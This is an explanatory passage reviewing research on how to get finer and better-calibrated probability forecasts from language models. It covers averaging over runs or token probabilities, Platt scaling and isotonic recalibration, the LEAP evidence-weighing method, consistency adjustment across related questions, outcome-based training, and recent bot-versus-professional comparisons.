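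A forecaster could instead use 500 questions to ask for each probability five times and average the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues tested comparisons against repeated sampling on quiz questions, with the same number of calls for each method. With five calls per question, comparisons did better by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. With 15 calls, the gains were 1.8 and 4.9 points.

Mozafari and colleagues' results suggest listing related events in one prompt and asking for all their probabilities together, which would take much less compute. The model can then compare the events as it writes, and its answers are already probabilities. An easy test of whether this improves forecasts would be to ask about the same events singly and in lists, then score both sets of answers.

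## How can a finer probability be recovered from coarse answers?

No other format has clearly beaten a stated probability on real forecasts, so much research now tries to improve the probabilities that models state. The methods include better instructions, averaging, recalibration and further training. Several lower the Brier score by 0.01 or more. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points adds at most 0.0006 to the score, so these gains must come almost entirely from correcting larger errors.

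### Telling a model not to round

The easiest remedy is to ask the model not to favour round numbers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this along with 36 other changes to a basic forecasting prompt. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt added the sentence "Make sure that your predictions do not unnecessarily favour round numbers."

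On average, this instruction made the Brier score worse by 0.011. That difference would be statistically significant on its own (z = 2.1), but not after correcting for the 37 prompts tested. The average forecast also rose from 45.3% to 47.9%, whereas swapping each round number for a close neighbor should have left the average about the same. So the instruction apparently changed more than the last digits of the forecasts.

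Asking the model in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur helped most, but the 0.014 improvement in the score was not significant after the correction either. Asking the model to start from a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule significantly worsened the score, by 0.030, as did asking it to propose five answers and pick the best, by 0.033. In a second study, which combined prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably helped. Newer models may respond differently.

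### Averaging over the numbers a model might have written

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the answers 60, 70 and 75. At temperature 0 it writes 70, but the average of the answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 69.5. For another event the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The model again writes 70, but the weighted average is 71, so averaging distinguishes two events that received the same written answer.

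Merdjanovska and colleagues used this method to refine confidence ratings in text classification. Because their model, Qwen3-32B, writes numbers one digit at a time, they multiplied the average tens digit by ten and added the average units digit. The number of distinct ratings per dataset rose from 8–12 to 630–2,227 across four datasets.

The new values contained little extra information. Averaged over the datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and calibration error barely changed (0.235 to 0.234). The researchers' preferred measure was accuracy after dropping the least certain answers, averaged over every fraction dropped. It rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but their version gives no credit for dropping only part of a group of tied answers, so some of the gain comes from having fewer ties. Averaging four sampled ratings did about as well (0.734) but took four times as much computation.

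Their formula can also go wrong when the likely answers have different tens digits. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 89 or 91, so the correct average is 90. If it writes 91, the software can read the probabilities of 8 and 9 as the tens digit, but it can read the probabilities for the units digit only when the tens digit is 9. The formula gives 85 + 1 = 86. If the model writes 89 instead, the formula gives 85 + 9 = 94. An exact average would require running the model again for each possible tens digit.

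Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, built a forecasting system on the same idea. They averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o might have written and used their spread to measure uncertainty. On 72 events, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone.

Averaging may explain little of the result, because the system also searched for news, analyzed trends and recalibrated its probabilities using other events from the same collection. The forecasts date from February 2024, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the researchers must have run the model later. Any news from after February would also have given the system an unfair advantage.

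The method needs token probabilities, which users cannot get from many leading models. Averaging several complete answers avoids that problem.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging a model's answers over several runs can give a finer probability. If it writes 70% in six runs and 75% in four, the average is 72%. This works only when the answers vary, because a model that writes 95% every time will average 95%.

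Averaging also reduces random error. If a model's forecasts for the same event have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that variation adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a single forecast, but only 0.001 to that of an average of ten. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found a gain of about this size in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with news search lowered its Brier score on ForecastBench questions by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142.

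Forecasters can combine several forecasts by averaging their probabilities or their log-odds. For forecasts of 50%, 90% and 99%, the plain average is 80%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%, because the most confident forecast counts for more. This helps if that forecast is based on decisive evidence and hurts if it comes from misreading the question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages the log-odds of five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can also shrink estimates toward a more cautious value, but on ForecastBench the best fit used no shrinkage.

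Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, then asked again with an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The models gave either a single probability or five weighted probabilities, which Jhang averaged. The table shows how often the answers fell within five points of 0 or 100%, and how far, on average, the extra sentence moved them in the right direction.

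| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five estimates | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |

Asking for five estimates made extreme answers less common in all 15 model setups that Jhang tested, but it also made the two small models in the table much less responsive to evidence. With one estimate, Qwen3 kept its previous answer for 23% of the sentences that should have raised the probability and lowered it for 14%. With five, it kept its answer for only 5% but lowered it for 34%, so on balance all of the additional movement was in the wrong direction.

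GPT-6.1 Sol lost much less. The weights also seem to contain some information, since in 14 of the 15 setups the weighted average responded to evidence more than the plain average of the same five numbers. The estimate with the highest weight responded even more. The scenes have no known probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which answers were more accurate. It also did not measure forecasts or confidence in quiz answers.

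In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Jhang measured how uncertain the models were about which number to write, using entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two numbers and 2 bits for an even choice among four. When the models gave a single probability, the averages were 0.77 and 0.65 bits, even after Jhang excluded answers with almost no entropy. When the models first wrote a few sentences of reasoning, the averages rose only to 0.90 and 0.68 bits. Averaging over number tokens would therefore often blend only about two numbers.

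Asking for five estimates raised the entropy to between 0.72 and 1.45 bits, depending on the model and format. But in about three quarters of its replies in the main weighted format, GPT-4.1 mini seems to have drafted its numbers in the text and then copied them into the final list. The tokens in the list then had almost no entropy. The same would happen with any reasoning model that reaches "70%" in its chain of thought and then repeats it as its answer.

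### Correcting numbers from a past record

Averaging cannot fix an error that every run shares. If events a model calls 95% likely happen only 85% of the time, its forecasts need to be recalibrated. A common method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to past outcomes. When the added constant is zero, a multiplier of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%, and a multiplier of 0.6 turns 95% into 85%.

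If several forecasters each know a different reason to expect an event, their combined evidence is stronger than their average forecast suggests. The average may then need to be moved away from 50%, for example by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. This adjustment is called extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents search for information and make forecasts, a supervisor searches further to resolve their disagreements, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. The paper calls Platt scaling essential and shows that it is mathematically equivalent to one class of extremizing methods.

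No such formula can separate two events that received the same number. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit with a calibrator that uses both the question and the model's forecast.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. For each event, it produces a distribution over possible probabilities, and the mean of that distribution becomes the new forecast. The researchers trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. Outcomes alone would not be enough to determine how wide the distribution should be, because two distributions with a mean of 60% imply the same 60% chance of the event even if one has a standard deviation of 7 points and the other 20.

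The table shows Brier scores on 1,614 later questions. Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of recalibration that also never reverses the order of two forecasts. The last row shows two models that their developers trained to forecast, starting from the Qwen3 models in the same columns.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.185 |
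| Average of runs (3 for Claude, 10 for the others) | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.169 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Token probability of "Yes" | – | 0.265 | 0.232 | 0.222 |
| Model trained to forecast | – | – | 0.137 | 0.157 |

Recalibration helped every model, usually more than averaging did. The calibrator did best, but it beat isotonic regression by only 0.003 or 0.004. Its advantage came partly from better discrimination. For Claude, AUROC stayed at 0.723 after Platt scaling but rose to 0.742 with the calibrator.

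The token probability of "Yes" did far worse than the stated probability, because the models wrote a rationale before answering.

Even when the researchers showed the calibrator only the question, without the model's forecast, it scored 0.140, better than all four models' stated probabilities. It had presumably learned which kinds of events seldom happen. Including Llama's forecast improved the score only to 0.136, and including Claude's improved it to 0.126. Much of the benefit of recalibration here may therefore come from learning base rates, which a better forecaster would already take into account.

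Recalibration also depends on new questions resembling those used to fit the formula. When Dai and colleagues applied their fitted formulas to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3 32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, while their own calibrator improved it to 0.228. Yuan and colleagues found that Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench 1.7% worse, but *AI forecasting in 2026* found that recalibration helped the Metaculus bots. A forecaster should therefore check a formula on recent questions that were not used to fit it.

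One way to reduce the mismatch is to fit a separate correction for each type of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* fits one for each source of ForecastBench questions, since stock price and election forecasts may need different corrections.

### Judging one piece of evidence at a time

Instead of correcting a final number, a forecaster can have the model judge the evidence and let ordinary software compute the probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, do this in five steps:

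1. An agent collects evidence, such as news articles and official pages.
2. The system sets a starting probability for each possible answer, from historical data if there are any and otherwise from the model's background knowledge.
3. The model reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each answer.
4. The software keeps only one piece of evidence from each source, so that two articles about the same report don't count twice.
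5. It converts the judgments into likelihoods and combines them with the starting probability by Bayes' rule.

When a question can have several right answers, "strong support" means that the evidence has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Such evidence multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Starting from 20%, one piece of strong support raises the probability to 59%, and a second raises it to 89%. One piece of strong opposition would then bring it back to 59%.

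These steps are large, so labels alone would not give a fine probability. The system gets intermediate values from differences in the starting probability and from adjustments to the strength of each piece of evidence. For example, it repeats each judgment several times and gives it less weight if the answers disagree.

This method lets a user remove one piece of evidence and see how the forecast changes. LEAP gave Georgia an 80% chance of winning the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship, which Georgia won. Without the official tournament page, the probability would have been 36 percentage points lower. A model that read all the same evidence at once favored Portugal, giving it a 33% chance.

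Chen and colleagues tested five models on 347 tasks, made up of 157 forecasts and 190 questions that required looking up a fact. Compared with reading all the evidence in one prompt, LEAP greatly improved the Brier score for two models, from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok 4.20 Fast and from 0.274 to 0.210 for GPT-5.4 mini. It slightly improved Claude Haiku 4.5's score and left the other two about the same or slightly worse. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 mini on 60 of the tasks to see which parts of the method mattered.

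| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| All evidence in one prompt, with LEAP's starting probability | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, averaged over two runs | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities instead of using Bayes' rule | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without a starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without removing repeated sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
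| LEAP with each judgment made once | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

A single prompt with the same starting probability and about the same number of tokens scored 0.250, so LEAP's advantage doesn't come only from its starting probability or from using more computation. But LEAP still needs the starting probability, because without it LEAP did worse than the single prompt.

None of these comparisons tests whether labels work better than numbers. That would require a version where the model gives a numerical likelihood for each piece of evidence and everything else stays the same. It is also unclear to what extent the model answered in words, because the main text describes qualitative labels but an appendix describes a prompt that asks for likelihoods. The benefit may come from reading the evidence one piece at a time and leaving the arithmetic to software.

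This division of labor may also explain why LEAP helped while the "Bayesian reasoning" prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial did harm. With that prompt, the model had to choose the prior, recall the evidence and do the calculation in one reply. The models and questions also differed, so there may be other explanations.

BIRD, a system by Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), takes a similar approach. The model lists factors that could affect an outcome and makes coarse judgments of how likely the outcome is under them, and a Bayesian model then computes the probability. According to Jhang, people in a pilot study for BIRD found it hard to agree on direct probabilities, so the researchers asked them for comparisons instead. Comparisons can confirm which of two probabilities is higher but not their values, so it is difficult to say whether BIRD's finer numbers are right.

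### Adjusting related forecasts together

Two related forecasts can also be used to correct each other. If a model gives a 70% chance of a rate cut and a 40% chance of no cut, the smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 100% gives 65% and 35%. But if the model got the 40% by misreading a date, 70% and 30% would be the better answer, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which pair is right.

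Yuan and colleagues' method therefore also uses the reasoning behind each forecast. For every ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones, including questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events. GPT-5.1 searched the news and made a forecast for each question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then read all the forecasts and reasoning together and produced revised probabilities.

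The researchers trained Qwen to lower the Brier score, reduce contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts. The table shows how the Brier score changed on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs on the original question | −6.6% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes contradictions | −2.8% |
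| Trained model reads forecasts without reasoning | −2.7% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% |

The trained model lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 and reduced contradictions by 82 to 90%. Without the reasoning, it did no better than the simple arithmetic adjustment. The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but became less accurate, so consistency alone wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

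Ten ordinary runs achieved about 70% of the improvement without extra training. A forecaster who already has to answer many related questions may get more from the new method, because the related forecasts are useful in themselves. But someone has to identify the relationships between questions, and the method is too slow and expensive for very large groups of questions.

The researchers used the trained model's token probability for "Yes" as its forecast, rather than asking it to write a number. Training on outcomes can evidently make such probabilities accurate.

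### Training models to give better numbers

Training can make the model itself give finer probabilities by rewarding accurate ones, as *ConfTuner* does for confidence in quiz answers. The probability estimator in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, by Wang and colleagues, learns from people's ratings of everyday statements. Jhang explains that it also learns from sentences known to make a statement more or less likely, which teach it whether a probability should rise or fall. People's ratings are finer than yes/no outcomes, but a model that learns from them will also learn people's mistakes.

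Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding its predictions according to what happened. Dai and colleagues tested two models trained this way. OpenForecaster-8B, by Chandak and colleagues (2025), was trained on Metaculus questions and about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, with rewards for accuracy and a good Brier score. Future-as-a-label-32B, by Turtel and colleagues (2026), was trained on 5,120 questions with a reward equivalent to the log score.

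Both models made better forecasts than the Qwen3 models they started from, as the table of Metaculus and Polymarket results shows. The larger model's Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.137, and the smaller one's from 0.185 to 0.157. But applying isotonic regression to the original models gave 0.137 and 0.141, so this simple correction matched training for the larger model and beat it for the smaller one, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Training also raised AUROC, by 0.016 and 0.030, which isotonic regression can hardly do because it keeps forecasts in the same order.

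The gains did not always carry over to new questions. On Kalshi, OpenForecaster-8B still had a better Brier score than its original model (0.244 against 0.258), but Future-as-a-label-32B did worse than its original (0.258 against 0.238).

Outcomes also provide very little information about small differences between probabilities. Suppose many events each have a 72% chance of happening. Forecasts of 72% would beat forecasts of 70% by an average Brier score difference of only 0.0004. On any one event, the difference is much larger: 0.012 in favor of 72% if the event happens, or 0.028 in favor of 70% if it doesn't. It would take about 8,000 such events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Telling 72% from 82% would take only about 320. A few thousand resolved questions can therefore teach a model to avoid large errors, but probably not to distinguish 72% from 70%.

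### How well the best systems forecast now

Bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters despite these limits. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that.

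In earlier comparisons of this kind, Metaculus's points were 100 times the difference in log score. If they still are, a lead of 0.26 points is like giving a 70.2% chance to an event that later happens, when the other team gave it 70%. A lead of 20 points is like giving it 85% instead of 70%.

The tie does not show how much any one remedy contributed, because the bots have also gained from better models and better search. Published systems provide the clearest evidence about methods. *AIA Forecaster* and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* both combine several forecasts and then apply Platt scaling. The bot team presumably benefited from averaging too, since its score reflects the forecasts of ten bots.
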